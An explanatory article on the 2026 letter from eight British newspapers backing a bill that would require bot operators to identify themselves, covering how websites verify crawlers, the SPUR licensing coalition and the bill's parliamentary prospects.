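# The British newspapers' call for a ban on deceptive AI bots

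## How a website knows which bot is visiting

In October 2026 the heads of eight British national newspapers, including the Guardian and the Sun, asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill that would make bots identify themselves to the websites they visit. Tobitt reported in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* (2026) that the bill would require anyone running a bot on UK websites to declare who they are, how to contact them and why they want the content.

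A bot is software that requests web pages automatically. Search engines have used bots since the 1990s to find and list pages. AI companies now run bots too, as do firms that copy pages in bulk (known as scraping) and sell the copies. The person or company that runs a bot is its operator. The people who run a newspaper's website see only the bot's requests, each a few lines of text, and must identify the operator from that text.

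### One page request

When a visitor opens an article, their machine sends a request to the newspaper's server, the computer that holds the pages. The request comes from an IP address, a number that marks a connection to the internet. The server sends the page to that address, so a visitor who gave a false one would not receive the article. But the address usually identifies a network, not a person. If the request comes from a rented machine in a data centre, the address leads to the company that rents out the machines.

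The request normally also carries a user agent, a line of text in which the visiting program names itself. In *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the technical standard on the subject, Koster, Illyes and colleagues recommend that this line describe the bot's purpose, and their sample includes a link to a page about the bot. Nothing enforces this, and the visiting program can put anything in the line because it supplies the text itself.

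Even honest user agents can be confusing. The line OpenAI publishes for its search bot is mostly what a Chrome browser on a Mac would send, with the bot's real name, OAI-SearchBot, near the end. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that a bot may run on real browser software and present itself as a browser so that pages display properly. The word "Chrome" in a user agent is therefore only weak evidence that the visitor is a person.

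Before fetching the article, a well-behaved bot fetches a file called robots.txt, which sits at a fixed place on the website and sets out which bots may fetch which pages. A short one might read:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's bot for collecting training material. In a website's robots.txt file, a slash stands for the whole site, and an asterisk covers every bot the file does not name. A bot follows the rules under its own name, or those under the asterisk if its name is missing. If the file has neither, no rules apply to that bot.

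The bot does all of this checking itself. The server only sends the file, so a bot that ignores the rules, or never fetches the file, can still request the article and get it. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and that a site that wants to control access should use a proper security measure, such as a password.

Last, the server sends the page or refuses to, and typically writes a line in its log either way. An owner can set the server to refuse particular addresses or user agents. Unlike robots.txt, this does stop requests, but only from visitors the owner can recognise.

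### Three lines in a log

Here are three invented entries, simplified, from one morning at a newspaper. The addresses come from ranges that internet authorities set aside for examples.

| Time | Address | Page | User agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:07 | 192.0.2.15 | /politics/budget | ExampleBot/1.0 (AI training) |
| 09:14:09 | 198.51.100.8 | /politics/budget | Googlebot/2.1 |
| 09:14:12 | 203.0.113.77 | /politics/budget | Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh) Chrome/131.0 Safari/537.36 |

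ExampleBot belongs to an imaginary AI company that publishes a list of the addresses its bot uses, and 192.0.2.15 is on the list. An earlier line in the log shows the same address fetching robots.txt, which at that point allowed ExampleBot in. The newspaper can fairly conclude that the request came from the company's machines. If it objects to AI training, it can change its robots.txt, block the addresses, or ask the company for payment. It cannot check what happens to the article afterwards, because the copy is now on the company's computers and the newspaper has only the company's word that it is used for AI training.

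The visitor at 09:14:09 gives the name of Google's search bot. Bot operators have a reason to use that name falsely, since few publishers are willing to block Googlebot and vanish from Google's results. Google provides ways to check whether an address is its own (described below), and this address fails. The newspaper therefore knows that the name is false, but it doesn't know whose bot this is, because the address belongs to a hosting company with thousands of customers. The hosting company may know which of them rented the machine.

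The newspaper can learn little from the entry at 09:14:12. In this invented case the visitor is a bot, but its address belongs to a home broadband provider and its user agent is that of an ordinary browser. As far as the newspaper can tell, the visitor could be a subscriber in Leeds or an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks for a user, that somebody told to open the page. A single request isn't enough to tell which. If the same address went on to request 4,000 articles within the hour, the newspaper would have good reason to suspect a bot, because nobody reads that fast, but it still wouldn't know whose bot it was.

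A newspaper that guesses wrongly about which visitors are bots either turns away readers or lets bots take its articles for free. In The House's *Anonymous bots are stealing from British businesses* (2026), Damian Hinds, the Conservative MP who put the bill forward, argued that the present situation pushes many website owners towards blocking all non-human traffic, which shuts out honest bots too.

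### Why the purpose matters

Whether publishers object to a bot usually depends on what its operator does with their pages. AI companies use those pages in three main ways.

Training means building an AI model from copied text. The article becomes a small part of that text, and the model's later answers may draw on it without sending readers back to it. Search indexing means listing the page in a search engine, so that people looking for news of the budget find a link and may follow it. Live retrieval means fetching the page when somebody asks an AI assistant a question, so that the assistant can use it to write an answer.

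OpenAI runs a separate bot for each purpose. GPTBot collects pages for training, OAI-SearchBot collects them for search, and ChatGPT-User fetches them when a user's question calls for them. A publisher can therefore admit OAI-SearchBot and refuse GPTBot. Refusing OAI-SearchBot keeps a site out of ChatGPT's search answers, although the site may still appear as a plain link. If a site admits both the search bot and the training bot, OpenAI says it may use a single visit for both purposes. The bot's name in the site's log therefore may not fully show how the copied page will be used, even when the operator is open about what its bots do.

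Publishers treat the uses differently mostly because of money. A search listing can bring in a reader who sees advertisements or subscribes. Training brings no readers, so a publisher may want to withhold its articles until an AI company pays for a licence to use them. Live retrieval is harder to classify because the answer may link to the newspaper, but Hinds complains that the user gets the journalism inside the assistant and never visits the site.

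Publishers' own settings show roughly the same preferences. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reported an analysis of almost 100 leading British and American news sites by Buzzstream, a digital PR company. Of these sites, 79% blocked at least one training bot and 71% blocked bots that fetch pages for retrieval or live search. Among the 50 biggest sites, 32 allowed the live-retrieval bot of Perplexity, an AI search company, while only eight allowed Anthropic's training bot. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, the Telegraph's head of search optimisation, attributed the blocking to "almost no value exchange". These figures count instructions in robots.txt, so they are good evidence of what publishers want but don't show whether bots comply.

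Robots.txt also works poorly for live retrieval. OpenAI says that because a user starts these visits, the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User. Until 9 December 2025, its documentation presented robots.txt as a control over all three bots, as PPC Land reported in *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Google takes a similar position, and its tools that fetch a page at a user's request ignore the file. A publisher that wants to keep these visitors out has to block them at the server, which it can do because both companies publish the IP addresses the visits come from.

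The large companies have promised a simpler system for AI training. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each said they would treat one new robots.txt group, `__usage_ai-training`, as a site's choice on AI training, according to Sasson in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (2026). The idea comes from a draft that Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted the same day to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. Anthropic has also pledged support, as Moon reported in *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* (2026).

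A publisher has to add the new group explicitly, because the asterisk group never counts as a preference under the new scheme, even on a site that already uses it to ban every bot. As of 1 November, none of the three companies in Sasson's report was acting on the signal, and Search Engine World advised sites to keep their GPTBot rules until OpenAI does. The signal covers only how a company uses content. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* explains that it does not govern whether bots can fetch the page.

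### Three kinds of deception

A deceptive bot does at least one of three things: it poses as a human reader, poses as another company's bot, or conceals its operator or purpose. *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) describes all three. The visitor with the ordinary browser line at 09:14:12 posed as a reader, and the false Googlebot posed as another company's bot.

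Concealing a bot's operator or purpose covers a wider range of conduct. A bot may identify itself as a bot but give a name that can't be traced to any company. Or an identifiable operator may say it is indexing pages for search while also selling them for AI training, and nothing in the bot's request would look wrong.

Identification is harder still when scraped articles are resold. Tobitt's January report notes that AI companies can get round robots.txt by having third parties do the scraping. An AI company's own bot might obey every rule on a site while the company buys the same articles from one of these scrapers. If any name appeared in the newspaper's log, it would be the seller's. A rule requiring bot operators to identify themselves would reveal the buyer only if it also required the seller to disclose who receives the pages.

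A bot can be hard to identify without being deceptive. A student who writes a small program to collect headlines, and keeps the software's default user agent, gives the newspaper no useful name but is not trying to mislead anyone. A count of bots that websites cannot verify therefore does not measure how many are deceptive.

### Stronger checks on identity

Since anyone can write anything in a user agent, websites look for evidence that is harder to forge. The simplest is a published list of the IP addresses a company's bots use. OpenAI and Google both post such lists, so a server can automatically check each visitor's address and detect a bot falsely claiming to be Googlebot.

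Lists have weaknesses. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, observe that addresses on cloud platforms have several layers of ownership. The platform owns an address, and a bot's operator rents it and publishes it as its own, but little ties that publication to the operator. Buying a dedicated block of addresses avoids the problem, but it is expensive and requires specialist knowledge, which makes it hard for small operators. A request can also come from a Google address without being Google's. Google's documentation gives the example of a customer's website, hosted on Google Cloud, that fetches news feeds for its own users.

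The reverse lookup uses the DNS, the internet's directory of names. Normally a computer looks up a name and gets an address, but a reverse lookup starts from the address and returns a name. In Google's example, looking up the address 66.249.66.1 returns a name ending in googlebot.com. The server then looks up that name and checks that it leads back to 66.249.66.1.

Both steps are necessary because whoever controls an address can make the reverse lookup return any name, including one that ends in googlebot.com. Only Google can decide which addresses the googlebot.com names lead to, so an impostor fails the second lookup, from the name back to the address. Google (2006) warned site owners that someone could fake the reverse lookup. It then recommended the double lookup in place of a public list of addresses, but now offers both.

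The newest method is the cryptographic signature, and the main proposal for it is called Web Bot Auth. The bot's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. For each request, the bot uses the private key to compute a signature that covers at least the website's name and the times when the signature takes effect and expires. The bot sends the signature with the web address of the public key. The server fetches the public key, normally keeps a copy for later visits, and uses it to check the signature. Nobody can produce a new signature that passes this check without the private key.

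Someone who intercepts a signed request can reuse it on the same website until it expires, so Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. They also let operators tie a signature to a single page. Because the proof no longer depends on the address, a small company on rented machines can identify its bot as reliably as Google can.

Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. Meunier and Major's text is a September 2026 draft in an IETF working group, and it expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. The robots.txt rules, by contrast, have the IETF's approval. Some companies already use Web Bot Auth. Google's *Changelog* records new guidance for site owners on 4 May 2026. In *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, Google says it signs only some of the requests from Google-Agent, the name its AI agents use, and tells websites to keep using IP addresses, reverse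 lookups and user agents as well.

A signature shows only that the sender holds a key published at a certain web address. In the words of the draft, it "says nothing about who operates the Agent", or about whether the bot is harmless. An operator with a bad reputation can drop one web address and start again at another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the method for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. A bot could also sign a statement of its purpose, but the website would then know only which key holder made the statement, not whether it was true.

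Address lists, reverse lookups and signatures share this limit because each compares a visitor's claim with something an operator has published. A match confirms an honest bot, while a mismatch, as with the false Googlebot, shows only that the visitor isn't who it claims to be. The visitor at 09:14:12 didn't claim to be a bot, so the website has nothing to compare. Meunier and Major say that a missing signature shows nothing about the sender, "not that it is automated, not that it is human". A newspaper also couldn't refuse every unsigned request without turning away its readers, whose browsers don't sign requests either.

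## The letter to the Prime Minister

No technical check can force an unwilling operator to give its name, so the newspapers asked for a law that would. On 16 October 2026 Press Gazette, a trade publication about the news business, carried Tobitt's report of a letter urging Andy Burnham to back the Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill. These people signed for the eight newspapers:

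| Newspaper | Signatory | Post | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Anna Bateson | Chief executive | Guardian Media Group |
| The Daily Telegraph | Chris Evans | Editor | Telegraph Media Group |
| The Times and The Sunday Times | Chris Longcroft | Executive vice-president and publisher | News UK |
| Daily Mail | Danny Groom | Chief executive | DMGT |
| The Sun | Dominic Carter | Executive vice-president and publisher | News UK |
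| Daily and Sunday Express | Geoff Maynard | Editor in chief | Reach |
| Financial Times | Jon Slade | Chief executive | Financial Times |
| Daily Record | Neil McIntosh | Editor | Reach |

Tobitt attributes the letter to "news and tech bosses", so the newspapers had allies in the technology industry. Magazine publishers were pursuing a similar aim in the United States. Guaglione (2026), in *Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal ‘bad bots’*, reports that more than 300 executives, including some from Condé Nast and Hearst, planned to lobby Congress for a bill against "bad bots".

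### What the papers agreed on

The papers had only made the same request of the government, although the words "agree on ban" in Press Gazette's headline could suggest a pact between them. Each paper could still license its articles to an AI company, block that company's bots or let them in. No ban was in force, because Parliament had not passed the bill.

The papers want to outlaw concealment by AI bots. The bill would not ban scraping itself if it became law. Hinds told Tobitt in June that it "doesn't seek to regulate AI models or dictate behaviour". As he describes it, a company could copy the Sun's whole website to train a model and still comply, as long as it declared who it was and what the copies were for. The Sun could then block the bot, ask for money or sue over copyright.

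The timing fits the parliamentary calendar, since UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026) lists 16 October for the second reading, the first Commons debate on a bill's general principles. Hinds belongs to the opposition, and Tobitt wrote in June that Hinds's bill was unlikely to become law without the government's backing. Burnham could provide that backing or introduce a similar bill of his own.

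Burnham was also new to the job. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the Prime Minister changed on 20 July and that the government then abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, dividing its work among other departments. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, had asked that department about government support for the bill, as it reported in *New UK bill seeks to address AI copyright issues*. The department's closure may have given the publishers one more reason to go straight to the Prime Minister. They also had no government AI bill to attach a disclosure rule to, since the King's Speech in May, which set out the government's planned laws, did not include one.

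### The argument for disclosure

The case for the bill includes factual claims, a judgement about what matters, and a forecast about payment. In the table below, the forecast comes from Tobitt's account of what the bill would do, and the rest comes from the letter.

| Step in the argument | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Bots that nobody can identify are taking valuable content | Factual: needs evidence of how many bots hide their operators |
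| These bots impose costs on businesses | Factual: needs evidence of what websites spend because of them |
| They weaken the market for trusted information | Factual: needs evidence of income lost to hidden bots in particular |
| Trusted information, including professional journalism, is critical to democracy | Mainly a judgement of value |
| Disclosure would let websites turn away operators who won't pay, and give AI companies a reason to make deals | Forecast: depends on how AI companies respond to a refusal |

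Hidden bots exist, but newspapers can't easily count them. *Fifth of News UK website traffic was 'non-human' in past six months* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that News UK classed a fifth of its website traffic over that period as non-human and was blocking 6% of all traffic as bad bots. A publisher may call a bot bad even if it gives its real name, so the 6% may include bots that aren't hidden. InPublishing's *New bill targets anonymous bots that target UK websites* put the share of bot traffic that is "unwanted or unverifiable" at 99%, but this figure may also include bots that give their real names.

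Slade, one of the signatories, told a media conference in June 2025 that publishers were spending "an enormous amount of money" on "just trying to hold stuff back", and that the bill was growing each year (Tobitt, 2026, *UK news giants form ‘NATO for news’ group to control AI scraping*). He knows what the Financial Times spends, but he has an interest in the outcome, and the remark includes no figure. A disclosure law would at best reduce the cost of detecting disguised bots, and newspapers would still have to pay to block bots that identify themselves.

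The claim about the market is harder to establish. In The House, Hinds compared the bots to unmarked vans whose drivers break into a warehouse, take everything on the shelves and sell it around the world. The comparison fits the anonymity and the resale, but a scraper copies articles without removing them. The newspaper may lose licence sales, because an AI company that can buy copies from a scraping firm has less reason to buy a licence. Tobitt reported an estimate by Matthew Scott Goldstein, a media consultant, that scrapers and brokers make up a $1 billion industry. Goldstein relied on data from a single company, and the industry's size does not show how much publishers would otherwise have earned.

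There is better evidence that publishers are losing readers to AI search. The Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, found that visits to publishers from Google had fallen by 33% worldwide, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). People are almost half as likely to click on a news link when Google shows an AI Overview, its AI-written summary of the results, according to *Revealed* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank. The release also cites publishers' forecast that search engines will send them 43% fewer visits over three years.

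Google's search bot identifies itself, so a disclosure rule would not stop people from reading Google's summary instead of the article. The losses from those summaries therefore do little to support the case against hidden bots.

The signatories also call trusted information critical to "our epistemic security", meaning roughly the country's ability to find out what is true. IPPR has the same worry about journalism but instead recommended collective licensing deals, labels showing where AI answers come from, and public money for an AI news service led by the BBC.

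The forecast about payment assumes that an AI company will want a deal once a publisher can refuse it access. Theo Bamber is chief executive of the News Media Association, the trade body that worked with Hinds on the bill. He told Tobitt that publishers would be able to see who wanted access and negotiate "on their own terms".

The BBC's experience suggests that publishers may earn nothing by refusing AI companies access to their content. The BBC tried to keep AI companies away from its content, and had no AI licence as of February 2026. When IPPR tested four AI tools, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini did not use the BBC at all. Perplexity still drew on it for 36% of the test questions, although the BBC had threatened Perplexity with legal action the year before. Whether an AI company will pay a publisher depends on how much it needs that publisher and how easily it can get the same news elsewhere.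 Disclosure could help by making it riskier to scrape anonymously instead of buying a licence, but it would not make any one newspaper indispensable.

The signatories also complain that the debate on AI "fixates on distant, existential risks" when "this harm is already here". Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future. The contrast may appeal to a Prime Minister looking for a modest measure he could take now. But it does not strengthen the evidence about bots, and the case for disclosure would be the same if the existential risks were close. The government's programme also contained no standalone AI bill, so the two causes were not competing for a place in it.

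### Why rivals signed together

The signatories compete for readers, and their dealings with AI companies differ. According to Tobitt's February report on the "NATO for news" group, the Guardian and the Financial Times both had deals with OpenAI, and Google was also paying them to display their journalism in AI products. The Telegraph had no AI licence. News Corp, the parent company of News UK, announced an agreement with OpenAI in May 2024 that covers The Times and The Sun.

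Other publishers have gone to court. OpenAI has around 20 licensing deals with publishers and faces a similar number of lawsuits, according to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026). The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Perplexity, but licenses its articles to Amazon.

The papers also differ in how often AI tools cite them. In its study published on 30 January 2026, IPPR put 100 randomly generated news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google AI Overviews, with personalisation switched off. It analysed more than 2,500 links in the answers. Google produced an Overview for only 61 of the queries, so the results for that tool come from a smaller sample.

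ChatGPT used the Guardian as a source in 58% of its answers. Reuters, the Independent and the Financial Times came next. The Telegraph appeared in 4% of answers, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none. There were about 100 answers, so chance could easily explain the Telegraph's lead over the Sun, but not the Guardian's lead over either. However, the queries were not a sample of what people ask, and the results describe the products as they were in January.

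IPPR attributes the uneven pattern partly to licences and partly to publishers blocking AI companies. The Guardian and the Financial Times fit that explanation, since both have deals with OpenAI and rank near the top. However, The Sun hardly appears even though it has a licence through News Corp. The experiment could not separate the effect of a licence from other influences, such as whether an article is behind a paywall or how well it matches the question. Citations also do not show which newspapers' articles OpenAI used for training.

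These differences help explain why the papers could agree on something as narrow as disclosure. The Guardian already sells access to articles that hidden bots take for free, and its paying customers have less reason to renew if their competitors can get the same articles from a scraper. A paper without a licensing deal, such as the Telegraph in February, needs to be able to keep bots out until somebody makes an acceptable offer. The Mail might want to appear in more AI answers or stay out of them, but either way it would help to know whose bots are visiting.

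A bill that set a price for news would probably have divided the newspapers. A publisher with good deals could lose money under a common rate, while one with no deals could gain. Hinds's bill would let each paper decide whom to admit and what to charge.

### The SPUR coalition

Some of the same publishers were already working together on licensing. The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched SPUR, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, in February 2026. Slade had proposed a "kind of NATO for news" the previous June, at the conference where he described the cost of holding bots back. Bateson and Anna Jones, the Telegraph's chief executive, also spoke on his panel.

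News UK, DMGT and Reach were not among SPUR's founders, although they publish five of the eight papers on the letter. Piers North, Reach's chief executive, told staff in March that the company was talking to SPUR and to similar groups in the United States, but needed "the right fit". DMGT joined SPUR's board in November, a month after the letter (Owen, 2026, *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*). Four of the letter's six newspaper publishers then had a seat on the board, while News UK and Reach were not listed as members.

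SPUR's members want common technical standards and licensing terms, so that AI companies can get journalism legitimately and publishers keep control of it. SPUR does not sell licences for its members or set prices, and members can still make their own deals. It plans to consider how payment should work. An AI company could pay each time its bot fetches a page (pay-per-crawl) or each time its product generates an answer (pay-per-inference). The choice matters because a company might fetch an article once and use it in thousands of answers. SPUR also hopes to influence Microsoft's pilot marketplace for AI content and a similar scheme that Amazon is planning.

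Two weeks before the letter, SPUR published a standard under which AI companies would record when their systems retrieve news content, cite it, or use it as evidence (Granger, 2026, *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard*). Such records would show what happens to an article after a bot has copied it. But companies would have to agree to keep them, and an operator that hides its identity is unlikely to agree. The standard and the bill therefore deal with different parts of the problem.

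More than 40 organisations joined SPUR on 12 October, including The New York Times, The Economist and the news agency Agence France-Presse, bringing it to more than 80 members in over 20 countries, according to The Straits Times. Press Gazette was among the new members, as an associate, which Tobitt disclosed. The main account of the letter therefore comes from a publication connected to the campaign for AI licensing.

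### Replies to the letter

Neither Downing Street nor any AI company appears to have answered the letter publicly. The government has said it is not pursuing an AI law covering all sectors, according to Mishcon de Reya, but it could still support a narrow rule about bots. Two weeks after Tobitt's report, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to honour a common opt-out from AI training, but the opt-out does not require bot operators to identify themselves.

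## The bill to make bots identify themselves

Damian Hinds, a minister in the last Conservative government, got the chance to put forward his bill through a random draw. At the start of each parliamentary session, MPs who are not ministers can enter a ballot to introduce a bill, without saying in advance what it will be about, and 20 win a place. Hinds came 13th in the draw on 21 May, according to *Ballot drawn for Private Members’ Bills* (2026), a notice from the Countryside Alliance, a rural campaign group that lobbies the winners.

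Hinds used the place for a bill he was developing with the News Media Association, and presented it to the Commons on 17 June. This stage, the first reading, involves no debate and requires only a title. Tobitt reported a week later that Hinds and the association were still drafting the text.

The Alton Herald, a newspaper in Hinds's constituency, reported that several MPs from different parties backed the bill. It also reported his argument that hidden bots particularly harm local papers, which rely on advertising and subscriptions to pay for reporters in courts and council meetings. Hinds conceded that the bill "would not solve every challenge facing local journalism".

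He is also concerned about other businesses. In The House he described bots that copy retailers' prices so relentlessly that the shops' websites crash, and bots that put flights in a basket without buying them, so that real customers can't book. The second example fits his bill poorly, because he describes a rule for bots that access and copy content, and a bot that holds airline seats may copy nothing of value.

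### What the bill would require

A bill's long title is a sentence that sets out its scope. The one UK Parliament gives for this bill provides mainly for "the registration of operators of specified automated online software" and for duties on those operators "with regard to the functions of that software", including how the software accesses material that others have published online.

Registration implies a register, which Hinds barely mentions in public. An operator could declare its name and purpose without one, by putting them in the bot's user agent. With a register, a bot might, for example, send a registration number with each request, which a newspaper could use to look up a company name and an address for complaints. That would help with bots whose names don't identify their operators. But an impostor could copy the number as easily as it copies the word "Googlebot", so the register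 would also have to list the bot's IP addresses or its public key.

The long title also covers more than the bill Hinds describes. He wrote in The House that his proposal "doesn't even tell the bots what to do". Duties about the "functions" of software could include rules on behaviour, such as a limit on how many pages a bot may request in an hour. Hinds may not want such rules, but other MPs could propose them as amendments.

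Nobody can settle these points from the bill's clauses because its full text does not seem to have been published. The text was not on Parliament's website when Pinsent Masons wrote about the bill, and *Automated Bots*, a note by another law firm, Wiggin, also describes it as unpublished. Tobitt's October report explains what the bill would do but quotes no clause. This is common at such an early stage. *Ballot Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament*, a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, warns that a bill awaiting its second reading may have no full text yet.

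The table sets out what the long title and the backers' statements reveal, and what they leave open.

| Part of the law | Indicated so far | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Bots covered | "Specified" software; the News Media Association speaks of bots that "systematically access and copy" content | Who specifies the software, how much copying is systematic, and whether AI agents count |
| Websites covered | "UK websites" | Whether the test is the owner's location, the server's or the readers' |
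| Operator | The person or company that runs the bot | Whether a company that pays for scraping, or buys the results, also counts |
| Declaration | Identity, contact details and purpose | Where the operator makes it, what proof it must give, and whether it must report a change of purpose |
| Register | Operators would have to register | Who keeps it, who can read it and what registration costs |
| Regulator | None named | Whether a public body would enforce the rule or leave it to the courts |
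| Penalties | None named | Whether operators would face fines, prosecution or claims from publishers |
| Exemptions | None named | Whether researchers, archives, journalists or small operators would get one |

The penalties matter most. Without them, an operator could ignore the disclosure rule as freely as it can ignore robots.txt today.

### How a private member's bill proceeds

The main obstacle for a private member's bill is time. These bills usually get 13 Fridays a session, or about 65 hours, according to the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament. Ballot bills have priority on the first seven. The seven MPs at the top of the ballot can each take the first slot on one of those Fridays, which virtually guarantees a debate. The other 13 MPs, including Hinds, have to take later slots. If the first bill of the day attracts a lot of speakers, the next may get no debate.

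The Commons normally stops debating these bills at 2.30 on a Friday afternoon. A clerk then reads out the titles of the bills still waiting, and each can pass its second reading without debate only if no MP calls out "Object". Parallel Parliament's *Friday 11th July 2025* (2025), a copy of the official record, shows several bills being blocked this way. The record identifies the objectors only as "Hon. Members", so readers cannot tell who they were.

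A private member's bill that meets an objection gets a new date, but it lapses if the session ends first. Most of those on the July list moved to 12 September. The Climate and Nature Bill, which MPs had begun to debate in January 2025, moved to 29 May 2026, by which time a new session had started.

Opponents can also stop a bill by talking until 2.30. Its supporters can force a vote only if at least 100 MPs vote to end the debate. According to the Countryside Alliance, most procedural hurdles disappear once a bill has passed its second reading, and its supporters then need to win votes in both Houses. A committee examines the text, the Commons considers it again in two further stages, and the Lords repeats the process.

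Hinds's bill would probably also need a separate Commons motion that only a minister can propose. Bills that create new public spending require one, and this bill would do so if a public body kept the register. Ministers could therefore block the bill without voting against it, by not proposing the motion. They could also rescue it by giving it some of the government's own time in the Commons.

Neither the trade press nor the law firms following the bill seem to have reported what happened on 16 October, or any new date. Tobitt wrote only that the second reading was due, in a report on the letter that went online shortly after two o'clock that afternoon, before Friday sittings usually end. The Commons most likely put the bill off to another Friday, since Hinds came low in the ballot and no minister had promised to help, but this is a guess based on how similar bills fare.

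The government's position is also unclear. Pinsent Masons reported that the technology department had not answered when asked whether ministers backed the bill, and Hinds was still hoping for their support in August.

The Countryside Alliance notes that a failed bill can still draw attention to an issue and win it support. Tobitt thought in June that this bill could well influence other legislation.

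### Why the bill leaves copyright alone

The press release for the bill, as Wiggin quotes it, rules out any change to copyright law, even though the publishers' underlying complaint is that companies copy their articles without paying. The recent history of AI and copyright in Britain suggests why.

In 2025 a group of peers tried to amend the government's Data (Use and Access) Bill to force ministers to write rules making AI developers more open about their use of copyright works in training. The government resisted, and the bill became law that June without such a requirement. The peers did win a legal deadline for the government to report on AI and copyright and make recommendations.

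In January 2026 two ministers, Liz Kendall and Lisa Nandy, admitted to a parliamentary committee that nobody had yet found a workable way to show which works AI companies train on, or to let owners opt out. The government published its reports in March and confirmed that it would make no immediate change to copyright law on AI training.

According to Pinsent Masons, it did promise to gather more evidence on how copyright law affects AI development, study the rules in other countries, support tools and standards developed by industry, and keep the licensing market under review. It declined to commit to a timetable for any of this.

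To back a copyright bill in June, ministers would therefore have had to reverse a decision they had announced three months earlier. A disclosure bill is easier for them to accept, and it fits some of the work they promised. Cerys Wyn Davies, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said better information on unauthorised scraping should help the government gather its evidence. However, ministers had offered to support voluntary standards, and Hinds wants a compulsory one.

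Hinds's rule also differs from the peers' amendments in whom it covers. If a scraping firm copied the Daily Record's archive and sold it to an AI developer, the amendments might have required the developer to reveal its use of the articles, even though another firm had copied them. Hinds's bill might apply only to the scraping firm.

If a bot declares its purpose on arrival, though, a newspaper can refuse it before it copies anything. A newspaper that learns from a developer's published list that its archive was used to train a model can complain or sue, but it can't undo the copying.

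A disclosure rule can also help businesses that get little protection from copyright. A retailer can't claim copyright in the price of a kettle, but it may still want to know whose bot checks that price every ten seconds. Hinds could therefore find supporters outside the press.

Wyn Davies argued that the effects of scraping can be dealt with only if Britain and other countries clarify their copyright law and support workable licensing. Her colleague Gill Dennis put more weight on disclosure, and described a wider view that licensing markets can't work properly until owners can see how others use their content. The two positions are compatible. Knowing who copied its articles tells a publisher whom to sue or invoice, but doesn't establish that the bot's operator owes anything.

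### Four visitors to a newspaper's website

The bill is hard to judge in general because its details are unpublished, so it helps to consider how it would apply to particular website visitors. If the law follows its backers' description, anyone whose bot systematically copies pages from UK websites would have to join a register and give each website a name, contact details and a purpose.

#### A declared training bot

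ExampleBot, the imaginary AI company's bot in the newspaper's log, already identifies itself by name and discloses that it collects pages for training. Its operator would comply with the bill, probably by filling in a form and adding contact details to the user agent. The newspaper would learn little, since it could already recognise and block the bot.

The bill's main change would be to make a false declaration unlawful. If ExampleBot's operator declared "search indexing" and then trained a model on the articles, it could face a penalty. The newspaper would still need a former employee, a lawsuit or a regulator's inspection to reveal the facts.

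Some honest operators would have to disclose more than they do now. For instance, when OpenAI uses one visit for both search and training, a full declaration would have to mention both. A company might also change its purpose later, copying an article for its search engine in 2027 and deciding in 2028 to train a model on it. Its original declaration would have been true at the time, so the law would cover the new use only if it required operators to report changes.

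#### An unnamed foreign scraper

A foreign firm would have little reason to comply if it copied British newspapers through home broadband connections and sold the copies to brokers, who sell them on to AI companies. Such a firm gets the articles by looking like an ordinary reader, and identifying its bots would let the newspapers block it.

The newspaper's log would look the same as before. If the law had any effect, it would be on companies further along the supply chain that have offices or customers in Britain, and that depends on what "operator" means. If the term includes anyone who pays for scraping, an AI company with a London office would have to ask its suppliers how they obtained their articles. Some companies might stop buying from suppliers that couldn't answer. If "operator" means only whoever runs the software, the buyer could carry on as before.

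The newspaper might therefore benefit without ever identifying the scraper, because the market for the scraped copies would shrink, though no one knows by how much.

#### A user's AI agent

The law would have to settle who counts as the operator of an AI agent. If a subscriber asks an agent to compare three newspapers' reports on the budget and the agent opens an article, the operator could be the subscriber or the company that makes the agent. Websites and AI companies are already arguing over whether such a visit should count as a bot's or a reader's.

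Hinds seems to want these visits covered, since he complains about bots that feed journalism to AI assistants "the moment a user asks a question". The News Media Association's use of the word "systematically" makes this less certain. One person opening three articles is not copying systematically, but a company whose agents open millions of articles for its customers might be.

An agent that runs on its maker's computers could easily comply with the bill. ChatGPT-User already identifies itself, and the declaration could name OpenAI without revealing who asked the question. The newspaper could then allow the agent, charge for its visits or block it.

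Identifying an agent is harder when it works inside the subscriber's own browser, because its requests come from the subscriber's connection and can look exactly like the subscriber's. The maker would have to build in a label, and some users would object, because a newspaper might refuse a labelled agent even when its user has paid to read the article. If the law exempted these agents, scrapers could claim the exemption by calling their software a personal assistant.

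#### A university archive

The fourth visitor is a university library that saves the front pages of British news sites every day so that historians can see what people were reading. The library would probably comply without complaint, since it has nothing to hide. The newspaper would gain a contact in case the library's bot slowed its website, and some assurance that the copies were not for sale.

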